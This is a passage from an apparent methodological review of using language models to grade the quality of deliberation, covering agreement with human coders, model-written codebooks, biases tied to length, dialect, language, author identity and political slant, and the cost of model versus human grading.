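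But alpha compares disagreement with the amount expected by chance, whereas Bosley's formula compares it with the largest possible amount. Two raters who picked codes from 0 to 4 at random would differ by 1.6 points on average. The formula would give them a reliability of 0.60, while their alpha would be 0. If the experts' codes were spread evenly over the scale, a program that gave every speech a 2 would have an average error of 1.2, and the formula would give it a reliability of 0.70. Several DQI criteria have shorter scales, on which a 1-point error is more serious.

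The errors are more useful for comparing criteria. On constructive politics, 25 examples brought the error below 0.5 points for all three models that Bosley examined most closely. Respect for counterarguments was much harder to grade. Even DeepSeek Coder 2, which had the lowest overall error, was off by about 0.9 points on that criterion with around 20 examples, roughly twice its average across all seven criteria.

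Missing context may explain this too. To decide whether a speaker ignored a counterargument, a coder has to know which ones other speakers raised. The experts could follow the debate, but the models saw only the first 500 characters of up to four earlier speeches.

For level of justification, the error of every model except GPT-4o rose with more examples. Bosley included example speeches in full but cut the speech to be graded after 3,000 characters. The models may therefore have graded shortened speeches against examples that had room for more justifications.

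### Six models on Israeli committee meetings

Shizgal and colleagues used newer models but measured a different kind of agreement, namely how far the models agreed with each other. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and five open-weight models, including one built for Hebrew, score 100 committee meetings of the Israeli parliament. Each model scored every segment of a meeting on every criterion, and the researchers averaged its segment scores to give one score per meeting.

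The researchers repeated this with six codebooks. One was the DQI, adapted to whole segments. They produced the others with the help of a model:

| Codebook | How it was made | Average alpha | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQI | Adapted from the original instructions | 0.40 | Respect for groups, 0.60 | Level of justification, 0.08 |
| Top-down | Gemini 3.1 Pro read academic work on deliberation | 0.49 | Respect and civility, 0.79 | Level of justification, 0.20 |
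| Bottom-up, English | Gemini 3.1 Pro read ten transcripts, with an English prompt | 0.57 | Procedural decorum, 0.83 | Emotional regulation, 0.15 |
| Bottom-up, Hebrew | The same, with a Hebrew prompt | 0.58 | Decorum and tone, 0.80 | Management by the chair, 0.36 |
| Bottom-up, corrected | The researchers merged and edited the previous two | 0.57 | Procedural decorum, 0.80 | Emotional regulation, 0.19 |
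| Hybrid | Google's notebook tool used both papers and transcripts | 0.46 | Civility and conflict management, 0.69 | Effectiveness of the moderator, 0.22 |

The models agreed best on respect or decorum under all six codebooks and worst on level of justification under the two codebooks for which the table includes it.

The alpha of 0.08 may be low because the meetings' justification scores hardly differed, rather than because the models read justifications differently. Two complete justifications are enough for the DQI's top code, and someone very likely gave two in a segment of about fifty speaking turns. Most meetings may therefore have scored close to the maximum with every model, in which case alpha would be near 0 even if the models' scores were almost identical. Alpha could also be low because some models were much stricter than others. The published alpha is compatible with both explanations,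 and we cannot tell from it how well the models would agree on the justification in a single comment.

This is less of a problem for respect. Some committee meetings are calm, and in others the chair keeps threatening to throw members out, so the models have large differences to detect.

### Codebooks written by a model

Shizgal and colleagues conclude that codebooks drawn from transcripts (bottom-up) are more reliable than those drawn from theory (top-down). The bottom-up codebooks have higher averages partly because they measure different criteria. When Gemini read the transcripts, it proposed criteria such as decorum, keeping to the topic and handling emotional moments, but not level of justification. Without that criterion, the average alpha of the six-criterion top-down codebook would have been about 0.55 instead of 0.49, close to the bottom-up figures.

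Choosing a codebook by how well models agree on it favours criteria that are easy to see in a text, so the measure could lose reason-giving, which many theorists consider central to deliberation. A codebook written from transcripts also reflects the setting they came from. Criteria about bereaved families at committee meetings or the chair's control of the room make sense in the Israeli parliament but would be of little use on Stanford's platform, which has no human moderator.

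People also need to read what the model has written. The English bottom-up codebook described unanimous agreement as a sign of good decorum, which would have penalised meetings where people disagreed. The researchers changed this to respectful disagreement and removed most of the examples taken from particular meetings. Agreement among the models stayed at 0.57 after these changes.

To test validity, Shizgal and colleagues also compared each meeting's total score with a separate benchmark. The rank correlations were similar for all six codebooks, from 0.59 to 0.66. But a model also produced the benchmark. GPT-6 Luna labelled each of the 36,341 exchanges of three consecutive turns as good or bad deliberation, and a meeting's benchmark score was its share of good exchanges.

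To check GPT-6 Luna, two people labelled each of 162 exchanges, and the researchers discarded any they disagreed on. The model's label matched the human label on 82% of the 50 exchanges held back for testing. With so few exchanges, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 90%.

Dropping the disputed cases makes the task easier because only exchanges with a clear answer remain, but the effect on accuracy is probably small here. The two annotators' alpha of 0.79 suggests that they disagreed on only about a tenth of the exchanges. Even if the model had been right on only half of those, its accuracy would have fallen by about 3 points. The more serious weakness is that no person rated the quality of a whole meeting. If GPT-6 Luna and the six graders share a habit, such as marking down heated language, that habit will raise the correlation and be mistaken for evidence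 of validity.

The exchanges were also very short, often only a few dozen words. A reader can tell from so little text whether people are being rude, but rarely whether anyone has justified a proposal. The benchmark therefore probably reflects civility more than reasoning. It provides some evidence that the codebooks can distinguish orderly meetings from chaotic ones, but very little about how well they measure argument quality.

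### Is reason-giving harder to grade than civility?

The table compares the findings. For the Delft thesis on House of Commons speeches, the two values are the models' weighted kappa with the lead coder and with the second coder.

| Criterion | Online comments | Parliamentary speech |
|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons | Models with people 0.20 to 0.39, people with each other 0.23 (Stolwijk and colleagues) | Models with each other 0.08 and 0.20 (Shizgal and colleagues); models with people 0.10 and 0.57 (Liu); more examples raised the error of most models (Bosley) |
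| Civility and respect | Models with people 0.47 to 0.56, people with each other 0.67 (Stolwijk and colleagues); better with the whole conversation (Berk and colleagues) | Models with each other 0.60 and 0.79 (Shizgal and colleagues); models with people 0.23 and 0.40 (Liu) |
| Responding to others | Models with people 0.24 to 0.35, people with each other 0.56 (Stolwijk and colleagues); better with the whole conversation (Berk and colleagues) | Error of about 0.9 points on counterarguments (Bosley); models with people 0.10 and 0.17 (Liu) |
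| Emotion, humour and stories | Reliable detection (Frey and colleagues) | Models with each other 0.15 and 0.19 on the handling of emotional moments (Shizgal and colleagues) |
| Seeking compromise | No result | Error below 0.5 points with 25 examples (Bosley) |

At first sight, agreement seems higher on tone than on reasoning. Models agreed with people more on incivility than on rationality in the news comments, and they agreed with each other more on respect than on justification in the Israeli committees. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues found something similar with debate texts, where PaLM 2 did well on appropriateness of style and GPT-3.5 did badly on whether the reasons were sufficient.

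But people find reason-giving harder to grade too, and their disagreement limits how closely any model can match their grades. If two coders' judgments reflect the same underlying quality plus independent errors, and correlate at r, then a perfect measure of that quality would correlate with either coder at only √r. For rationality in the news comments, where r was about 0.23, this ceiling is about 0.48. The next table compares the three larger models in that study with the ceiling for each criterion, using correlations estimated from the models' precision and recall.

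| Criterion | Highest possible correlation with one coder | Models' correlation with the human codes | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incivility | 0.82 | 0.50 to 0.57 | 61% to 70% |
| Rationality | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.41 | 63% to 86% |
| Interactivity | 0.75 | 0.24 to 0.37 | 32% to 49% |

By this estimate, the models captured people's shared judgments of rationality at least as well as those of incivility. Most of the apparent difficulty with rationality came from the criterion rather than the models. The estimate is rough because the coders' errors may not be independent, and their alpha for rationality excluded the use of external evidence, which was too rare to test. Even with a fair correlation, a model can flag the wrong number of comments. GPT-4o reached 71% of the maximum for rationality but flagged less than a quarter as many comments as people did.

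The results from parliaments don't settle the question. Shizgal and colleagues had no human scores for individual criteria. In Liu's thesis, the models agreed with the second coder more on justification (0.57) than on respect for groups (0.40), the reverse of the expected order. Nearly all of those speeches were neutral towards groups, so there was little disrespect to detect. Half of the news comments were uncivil, which gave a model many examples of both civil and uncivil comments to distinguish. How hard civility is to grade therefore depends partly on how much it varies in the discussion. No study here gave one model the same codebook for both comments and speeches, so the effect of the setting is unknown.

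Rating how people respond to others is more likely to be a real weakness of the models than rating reason-giving. They did poorly on it in the news comments, in Congress and in the House of Commons, even though the coders of the news comments agreed with each other reasonably well. In at least the first two cases, the models were given little or nothing of what the speaker was responding to, which an organiser can fix by including more of the discussion in the prompt. A better model will not help much with a low score for reason-giving if people cannot agree on what counts as a reason, so the organiser should first rewrite the criterion until two human raters can apply it consistently.

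## Systematic errors that agreement figures can hide

An agreement figure summarises how closely a model's scores match people's across a whole sample, but it does not show which contributions the model gets wrong. Random errors largely cancel out in an average, but a systematic error shifts the scores of every contribution of some kind in the same direction, so averaging more contributions does not reduce it.

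Suppose the forum about Mill Street receives 1,000 comments, 200 of them from people writing in a second language. Human ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, both for these writers and for everyone else. A model grades the same comments with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.6. It also scores the second-language writers half a point too low and everyone else an eighth of a point too high, so its overall average matches the human one. The table compares this model with a second one that makes only the random errors.

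| | Random errors only | Random errors and a group error |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, all comments | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Correlation with people's ratings | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Average score, second-language writers | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Second-language writers' comments in the top 100 | about 20 | about 8 |

The correlation hardly changes because the group error adds little to the total variation. People's ratings have a variance of 1, the random errors add 0.6² = 0.36, and the group error adds 0.2 × 0.5² + 0.8 × 0.125², or about 0.06. The correlation is 1 / √1.42 = 0.84 with the group error and 1 / √1.36 = 0.86 without it, and most researchers would be pleased with either. But if the scores follow a bell curve, an organiser who highlighted the top 100 comments would choose 4% of the comments by second-language writers and more than 11% of the rest.

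Repeated runs would make the problem harder to notice. If the median of many runs removed all the random error, the correlation would rise to 0.97, but the second-language writers would still score half a point too low. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found a real example of consistent error in *Reliability without Validity*, where they had 21 models judge pairs of chatbot answers. One of the most consistent, Qwen 3 8B, gave almost the same verdicts on every run but favoured one of the two positions on the page by about 69% to 31%.

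A researcher can look for group errors by subtracting the human score from the model's score for each contribution, then comparing the average difference between groups. If the model scores everyone higher or lower than the human raters by the same amount, these averages will be equal. This test fails if the human raters make the same error as the model. A matched-pair test avoids that problem because it needs no human scores. The model grades two versions of the same contribution that differ in only one feature, such as dialect, so any consistent gap between the scores must come from that feature. People only have to check that both versions contain the same reasons.

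### Length and polish

Longer comments have more room for reasons, and the study of climate discussions summarised by The Living Library found that they tend to get higher argumentation scores from people. A model that gives longer comments higher scores is therefore not necessarily wrong. It makes an error if it rewards length more than people do, which could happen if it learned from texts in which length and quality usually go together.

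Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows how to test for it. The researcher fits a straight line to the differences between model and human scores:

model score − human score = a + b × length

If b is 0, length affects the model's scores as much as people's. Kishore tried the test on simulated scores for 120 short written requests, with a length error built in. The usual checks all looked good, as the combined model scores correlated at 0.88 with the human average and the two averages were almost identical. The test still found that model scores rose by 0.23 points more than people's for each standard deviation of length (about ten words). Because the data are simulated, this shows that the test works but not that any real model has the error.

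The slope can mislead if the model uses a wider range of the scale than people do. Long comments are better on average, so such a model would give them extra points even if it ignored length. Comparing correlations avoids this problem. In Kishore's data, length had a correlation of 0.38 with the human scores and 0.56 with the model's.

For real models, the best evidence comes from pairs of chatbot answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In other pairs, both answers had the same content, but one used headings and bullet points and the other was in plain prose. A fair judge would call every pair a tie. The table shows how often each model chose the longer or formatted version minus how often it chose the other one.

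| Model | Preference for the longer version | Preference for the formatted version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With only 50 pairs, chance could move a length figure by as much as a quarter of a point, so Claude Sonnet 4 may not prefer short answers. The preference for formatting is too large to be chance in four of the five models. Those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose it 57% of the time on average.

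Norman and colleagues also tested newer models and conclude that the length problem has nearly disappeared. In all 21 models, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011. These values are suspiciously small, because with about 2,400 pairs, even a judge with no length preference would typically show a correlation of around 0.02 by chance. One possible cause is that the models judged each pair in both orders, which would cancel a real effect if the calculation did not reverse the length difference along with the answers.

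*Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) provides better evidence that models can resist padding. It tested a scoring system built on a language model and found that meaningless extra text did not raise scores, while repeating part of an answer generally lowered them. Spelling errors affected scores only when more than 30% of the characters were wrong. Earlier studies had found that human raters score misspelled texts very differently, so a model may treat spelling errors more fairly than the people who check it.

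Length can also affect a model's accuracy without raising its scores. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) found that models given plain instructions ranked short arguments more accurately than long ones. Adding examples and reasoning steps to the prompt reduced this difference.

Apart from that last study, none of this evidence comes from debate or deliberation. But an organiser can easily run the same test on a forum by adding a sentence such as "I have thought about this for a long time and it matters to all of us" to 50 comments and grading them again. The sentence gives no reason, so the justification score should not change. Removing headings, bold type and bullet points before grading solves most of the formatting problem.

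### The author's identity, dialect and first language

A model may grade the same words differently if the prompt says who wrote them. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 contentious topics. Each model rated every statement ten times, once with no author named and nine times with a different author named, for 192,000 ratings in total. Naming "a person from China" as the author lowered agreement in all four models. Agreement fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by about 6 points out of 100 overall and 24 points on international politics.

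One example suggests how this happens. DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was described as "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. The model had judged whether the opinion suited the author, which is irrelevant to the strength of the argument.

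The study measured agreement with a statement, and the effect on scores for argument quality could be smaller. An organiser can largely avoid the problem by leaving names, locations and profile details out of the prompt, including those attached to earlier comments. Participants will still sometimes identify themselves in the text, and they have good reason to if the codebook gives credit for personal experience.

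Dialect is harder to remove because it is part of the text. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard American English version that crowd workers wrote to keep the meaning. Three models rated every text from 1 to 5 on traits such as articulate, polite and intelligent. They rated the standard version as more articulate, with an effect size of about 0.6 to 0.7 (the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps).

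The gap usually grew when the models saw both versions side by side. For DeepSeek-V3, effect sizes rose by about half on average. Pairwise grading works well for rankings, but a ranking built from comparisons may therefore place dialect speakers lower than one built from separate scores. Telling the models to be fair helped in many cases but not reliably.

These results come from tweets and from small or older models, and being articulate is not the same as giving reasons. In deliberation, the criteria closest to the traits in the study, such as clarity and civility, are most at risk. To grade level of justification, a model has to find a demand and a complete reason, which should leave less room for an impression of the speaker to affect the grade.

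The largest study of second-language English, *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026), concerns essays. It used an open-weight model trained on 480 human-scored essays to score 12,100 others from an English test, written by speakers of eleven languages. Human examiners had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. The model put 78% of the essays in the same band as the examiners did (weighted kappa 0.70), and its accuracy was similar across all eight essay topics. But within each band, it gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gap was widest among medium-band essays, at 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 0.30 among high-band essays and 0.21 among low-band ones.

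Part of this gap may reflect real differences in essay quality. The bands are broad, and the European group had more high-band essays (43% against 22%), so its essays probably sat nearer the top of each band. If each group's true scores follow a bell curve, the published band counts imply that this explains roughly 0.08 of the 0.33-point gap in the medium band and about half of the gap in the high band. Examiners' errors would explain some more, because a medium-band essay from the stronger group is more likely to be a high-band essay marked too low. Some of the gap probably remains, and Gayed found no sign that the mix of languages in the training essays caused it.

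A forum is not usually meant to measure participants' English, so a score for justification should not depend on it. "If street close for cars, people stop to drive and whole town has clean air" deserves the same 2 as the fluent version. To check whether the model marks such comments down, an organiser can have somebody put 50 of them into standard English without adding reasons, and have the model grade both versions. If the score differences between versions have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, 50 pairs give the average difference to within about 0.2 points.

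In multilingual forums, scores can also depend on the language of a post. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) gave models the same content in different languages and found that average scores differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. This study did not test deliberation either, but it shows that the direction of an error is hard to guess, since the less widely used languages scored higher here, whereas non-standard English scored lower in the dialect study. Until an organiser has tested the model on translated pairs, a difference in scores between the French and Hindi parts of a forum is weak evidence about the participants.

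### Political slant

A model that leans towards one side of an issue could rate that side's arguments as better supported. How much this matters depends on the codebook. Scoring cogency involves judging whether the premises are believable, so the grader's own beliefs inevitably affect the score. The DQI measures only whether the reasoning is complete, so a slant is less likely to affect the score.

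The evidence is indirect, because it concerns which statements models endorse and how they describe conflicts. Germani and Spitale cite earlier research in which reward models, which developers use to steer a language model's training, favoured left-leaning statements even when the researchers trained them only on statements known to be true. In Germani and Spitale's own data, DeepSeek Reasoner's written reasoning about Taiwan showed a conflict between assessing the argument and staying in line with the Chinese government's position. This kind of interference would distort a quality score, but Taiwan was the most divisive of the 24 topics, and the four models mostly agreed with each other on the rest.

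*Poli-Bias* (2026) has a good test design. It describes the same conflict twice, with the same legal facts but the countries swapped, and compares how the model frames the conflict, how severe it rates the conduct, how it argues, which norms it applies and whom it holds responsible. Looking at these separately can reveal a slant that a single verdict hides, for instance if a model accepts the same facts but calls one country's action a "security operation" and the other's an "invasion".

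For the Mill Street forum, an organiser could write pairs of mirrored comments. "Close the street, because people will drive less and the air will be cleaner" and "Keep the street open, because customers will keep coming and the shops will survive" both connect a demand to one complete reason. Across about 30 such pairs, neither side should score higher overall on level of justification. Comparing the average scores of real comments from each side would not test this, because one side may have argued better. The difference test can be used on real comments if the human raters include supporters of both sides.

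### Machine-written text

Some participants will use a chatbot to write or improve their comments, and a model grader might favour those comments. The most relevant evidence comes from competitive debate. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, had 23 models score 631 opening speeches of about 600 words on 76 topics. IBM had collected the speeches to evaluate Project Debater, a computer system that debates people. Expert debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and older automatic systems produced the rest, sometimes by joining arguments that people had written. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side.

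Five strong models ranked the speeches much as people did, and their average scores across the eight sources had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.92 with people's. But they gave lower scores, and the gap varied by source. Qwen 2.5 72B gave the expert debaters about 4, as people did, but it gave speeches by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. Adding a constant to every score would not correct such a grader, because its error depends on how good the speech is.

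The researchers then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, two per topic. All five judge models scored these above the speeches by expert debaters. Nobody collected human ratings of the new speeches, so it is unclear whether the judges were biased or right.

There is a good case that the judges were right to rate GPT-4.1's speeches highly. The same kinds of judges had marked the older machine-written speeches down severely, so they do not favour machine writing as such. Three of the five judges came from companies other than OpenAI, so a preference for OpenAI's own style cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-4.1's speeches were also clearly structured, with an opening, three arguments and a summary, which is a merit in an opening speech.

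However, the comparison was unfair to the debaters because their speeches were transcripts of recordings, while GPT-4.1 produced tidy written paragraphs. When the researchers analysed the reasons Llama 3.3 70B gave for its scores, coherence and clarity stood out for the GPT-4.1 speeches. An audience in the hall might have found the debaters just as clear, so some of the gap probably reflects the difference between speech and writing. Measuring how much would require new ratings. An editor could turn the transcripts into clean paragraphs without changing the arguments, and people could then rate both sets without knowing which speeches GPT-4.1 wrote.

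*Argument Collapse* (2026) provides some evidence against a general preference for machine-written arguments. In essays on public debates, a model built to predict which writing people prefer chose machine-written claims over paraphrased human claims 64% of the time, but it had no significant preference when the human claims were in their original words. Paraphrasing had apparently made the human claims slightly worse. In matched-pair tests, a rewritten comment may likewise lose points for clumsy rewriting, so it is safer to rewrite both versions.

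The codebook itself can favour machine-written text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that people more often argue from personal experience, while essays written with language models contain more statistics, logical arguments and expert opinions. A codebook such as the DQI, which ranks a complete inference above an illustration, would give the second style higher scores even if an unbiased person applied it.

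Whether high scores for such text are a problem depends on how the scores are used. If an organiser wants to show readers the best arguments, it may not matter who wrote them. But a researcher who wants to know whether a discussion improved people's reasoning would be misled if scores rose only because participants used chatbots more as it went on. A chatbot could also help second-language writers avoid the penalty described above. To measure how much polishing raises scores, a researcher can have a model polish a sample of comments without adding reasons, check that it added none, and compare the scores before and after.

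### Whose judgment the model reproduces

All the difference tests assume that the human score is correct, but people disagree about argument quality, and some groups disagree more than others. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, by Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, combines ratings by experts, students and crowd workers of the same 304 debate texts. These are the texts Wachsmuth's experts rated, except for a few that contained no argument. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for overall quality.

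| Raters | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Experts | 0.44 |
| Students | 0.23 |
| Crowd workers | 0.14 |
| Experts and crowd workers together | 0.18 |
| Experts and students together | 0.13 |
| All three groups together | 0.12 |

The students' figure is lower than the 0.37 that Mirzakhmedova and colleagues reported, probably in part because it includes every student, while the 0.37 uses only the three ratings that agreed most.

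The researchers then calculated how well a perfect copy of one group would predict another. On a scale from 1 to 3, a model that reproduced the experts' average for every text would be off by an average of 0.69 points when compared with the students and 0.43 when compared with the crowd workers. The experts' averages followed the same general trend as the crowd's but were almost unrelated to the students'. A model could therefore pass a test against experts and fail one against students with the same scores.

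Some of this disagreement is carelessness, which alpha cannot separate from real differences of opinion. But agreement was low even among the experts who had designed the taxonomy, which suggests that much of the disagreement is real and therefore useful to know about. If half the residents think the story about the van accident is the best comment on Mill Street and the other half think it irrelevant, an organiser should know that before deciding whether to highlight it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that replacing people with models on such contested tasks can lose this information, because models agree with each other more than people do. Reporting the spread of the human ratings next to their average keeps some of this information.

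The raters' backgrounds are often unknown. Romberg and her co-authors reviewed 103 datasets of argument quality, 89 of them in English. They found no information about the raters for 45 of the datasets, and in only five had raters been chosen to balance characteristics such as gender or political views. More than half of the datasets with human ratings relied on students and researchers, typically from computing or linguistics. A grader that agrees closely with these ratings may be reproducing the preferences of a small and highly educated group.

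Evidence conflicts on whether models agree more with some groups than with others. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with individual raters on four datasets about toxic, offensive and polite language, and found that the models did not consistently favour any group. They agreed more with white raters about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white raters on one of the toxicity datasets. The largest differences were only about 5%. Disagreement among the human raters predicted the models' agreement with them far better than gender, race or education did, partly because any answer to a question that splits people evenly will disagree with half of them. The choice of model and prompt also mattered.

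Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern, but *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports that models not told whose view to take tend to align with white, college-educated raters. The two studies may conflict partly because Brown and colleagues put all non-white raters together. This could hide a model's failure with one group, like the failures with Latinx raters that Omar and colleagues found on chatbot safety. Neither of the two conflicting studies covered argument quality. An organiser with raters from several groups should therefore calculate the model's agreement with each group separately, and look closely at the contributions on which the groups differ.

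### Changes of prompt and model

A model grader's errors also change with the model and the wording of the prompt. Kishore cites a study in which Baumann and colleagues replicated 37 annotation tasks with language models. About 31% of hypothesis tests led to a wrong conclusion, depending on the model and prompt. A model's good record on one set of material is weak evidence that it will grade other material well. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on one set of chatbot answers and twentieth on another.

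Kishore's main proposal is to measure these effects with generalizability theory, a method from educational testing. The researcher grades the same contributions with several acceptable wordings of the prompt, several models and several runs, then splits the variance of the scores by source. If p is the number of prompts, m the number of models and r the number of runs, the error that can change the order of the contributions is

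error = V_prompt / p + V_model / m + V_both / (p × m) + V_run / (p × m × r)

V_prompt measures how much rewording the prompt changes the order of the contributions, and V_model measures how much changing the model does. V_both measures reordering specific to one combination of prompt and model, and V_run measures variation between identical runs. The share of variance that reflects stable differences between contributions is V_stable / (V_stable + error).

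In Kishore's simulated data, V_stable is 1.089 and the four error terms are 0.052, 0.154, 0.072 and 0.108. One run of one prompt on one model gives 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.386) = 0.74. Five runs raise this to just 0.78, because they reduce only the last term. Two prompts on two models give 0.88 with four requests instead of five. Real models will have different variances, but the formula explains why a high alpha between repeated runs (0.93 in this example) does not show that another reasonable prompt would give the same scores. If every model preferred long comments, that preference would count as stable variance here, so a high result does not replace the tests for particular errors.

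Providers can also update a model without telling its users. Gayed describes an earlier study of learners' essays in which the correlation between models' scores and human scores fell between two dates. An organiser who graded one forum in spring and another in autumn could mistake such a change for a difference between the participants. Participants may also start writing to score well once the scores affect them. Behrendt and colleagues report a similar effect, in which highlighting good posts changes how people write.

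An organiser can guard against model changes by keeping a fixed set of about 100 contributions and grading it again whenever the prompt or model changes. The average scores may match even if the errors now affect different kinds of comments, so the organiser should compare the scores separately for long comments, short comments and each group of speakers. Kishore also recommends recording the exact model version and the date, keeping the raw output, and using open-weight models where possible. If the provider has already withdrawn the old model, the organiser can still compare its saved scores for the fixed set with the new model's scores.

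## What grading costs with models and with people

Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about four characters in English, and they charge more for text the model writes (output) than for text it receives (input). In 2024, *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* estimated that grading a 45-minute deliberation event with GPT-4 costs under $4 and that one human rater costs four times as much. The estimate is for an event with 30 to 50 contributions, about as many as a single room produces. "Shaping Our Future" had 116 rooms, so grading a real event can cost a hundred times more.

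### The Stanford estimate, step by step

The cost of a model grader is

cost = contributions × criteria × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The Stanford researchers assumed 30 to 50 contributions, each graded on four criteria in separate requests, with 200 to 1,000 input tokens and 20 output tokens per request. OpenAI then charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. At the midpoints of these ranges, 40 contributions need 160 requests of 600 input tokens each. That makes 96,000 input tokens ($2.88) and 3,200 output tokens ($0.19), or $3.07 in total.

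The estimate for a human rater is based on an assumed 20 seconds per criterion and California's minimum wage of $16 an hour. One rater would take 53 minutes to produce the same 160 scores, at a cost of $14.22. Three raters would cost $42.67.

| Case | Contributions | Input tokens per request | GPT-4 | One human rater | Human cost ÷ GPT-4 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the range | 30 | 200 | $0.86 | $10.67 | 12 |
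| Middle | 40 | 600 | $3.07 | $14.22 | 4.6 |
| Top of the range | 50 | 1,000 | $6.24 | $17.78 | 2.8 |

"Under $4" and "four times" hold for a typical discussion but not at the top of the range. Even the middle case may be too low for "Shaping Our Future", where the average contribution had 514 characters, or about 130 tokens. If a topic drew ten contributions, the average request would have contained four or five earlier ones for context, the one being graded and perhaps 250 tokens of instructions, or about 950 tokens in all. At that length, the discussion would have cost about $4.75.

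Sending all the earlier contributions on a topic with each one to be graded gets expensive in long threads, because doubling the number of contributions roughly quadruples the earlier text the model has to process. The added cost hardly matters for a 45-minute conversation split into several topics, but it does for a forum thread with hundreds of comments.

### Whether 20 seconds is enough

The human estimate is probably too low, because the raters had to read the discussion as well as score it. At 240 words a minute, a rater needs 15 minutes to read 40 contributions of 90 words. This reading speed is an assumption, as are all the reading speeds and wages below except the $16. That leaves 38 minutes for 160 scores, or about 14 seconds each. A practised rater could pick a number in that time, but the Stanford raters also wrote a sentence to justify each score, and typing a dozen words usually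 takes longer. At 40 seconds per criterion, one rater would cost $28.44 per discussion.

Human checks of a model typically use random samples, which take longer to grade per contribution than a whole discussion read in order. A rater who grades in order reads each contribution once and remembers what came before. With a random sample, the rater moves between rooms and has to read the earlier contributions on the topic every time. If there are four or five of them, reading takes about two minutes and scoring four criteria takes another minute. That total of three minutes per contribution is more than twice the 80 seconds in the Stanford estimate.

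The estimate also leaves out the cost of training the raters, as the researchers point out. Using a model avoids that cost only if the organiser needs no trained raters, and an organiser who wants to test the model still needs them.

### Current prices

Current models are much cheaper per token than GPT-4 was. The table shows the middle case recalculated with prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*.

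| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Score and short reason | With 500 tokens of private reasoning per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in 2024 | $30 / $60 | $3.07 | Not applicable |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (leading) | $8 / $40 | $0.90 | $4.10 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight), off-peak | $0.66 / $1.98 | $0.07 | $0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (cheap) | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.01 | $0.05 |

OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price as Fable 5.2, and OpenAI has charged the same for GPT-6 Luna as Anthropic does for Haiku 5.5. The choice of company therefore makes little difference to the cost of grading.

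The last column matters because the organiser also pays for a model's private reasoning. Google, for example, states that its output price includes thinking tokens. The 500 tokens are a guess, but with them the leading model costs more per discussion than GPT-4 did, so private reasoning can cancel the whole fall in price since 2024. DeepSeek's model reasons by default, but the user can turn this off. The easiest way to get a real figure is to grade 20 contributions and check the number of tokens on the bill.

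The price also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Anthropic says its models since Claude 4.7 produce about 30% more tokens for the same text than its earlier ones, which could raise the $0.90 for Fable 5.2 to about $1.16.

Two discounts can lower the cost. Anthropic charges half price for batches of requests that don't need an immediate answer, which suits anyone who grades a discussion after it has ended. It also offers caching, which stores the beginning of a prompt for later requests to reuse. On Fable 5.2, storing text costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each reuse costs 0.025 times that price. Across four requests about the same contribution, the shared text would cost 1.25 + 3 × 0.025 = 1.325 times its normal price instead of 4 times, a saving of about two-thirds. But only text at the start of a prompt can be reused, and the Stanford prompt puts the criterion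 before the transcript. To get the discount, an organiser would have to move the criterion to the end and test the new prompt, because changing the order can change the scores.

In a long thread, the savings are worth the trouble. If every request contains all the earlier comments, grading a thread of 100 comments of 130 tokens each takes about 2.7 million input tokens, which costs about $22 on Fable 5.2 and less than 30 cents on Haiku 5.5. Showing the model only the last few comments is simpler if the criterion doesn't depend on the rest.

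Prices can fall or rise. Fable 5.2 is cheaper than its predecessor, which cost $10 and $50 according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. But in August 2026 DeepSeek raised the output price of its smaller V4-Flash model from $0.28 to $1.32 per million tokens at peak hours, according to Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026). V4-Pro also costs twice as much at peak hours as in the table, but that would still be only 14 cents per discussion without private reasoning. An organiser who grades a few dozen discussions would barely notice the increase.

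### Repeated runs and several models

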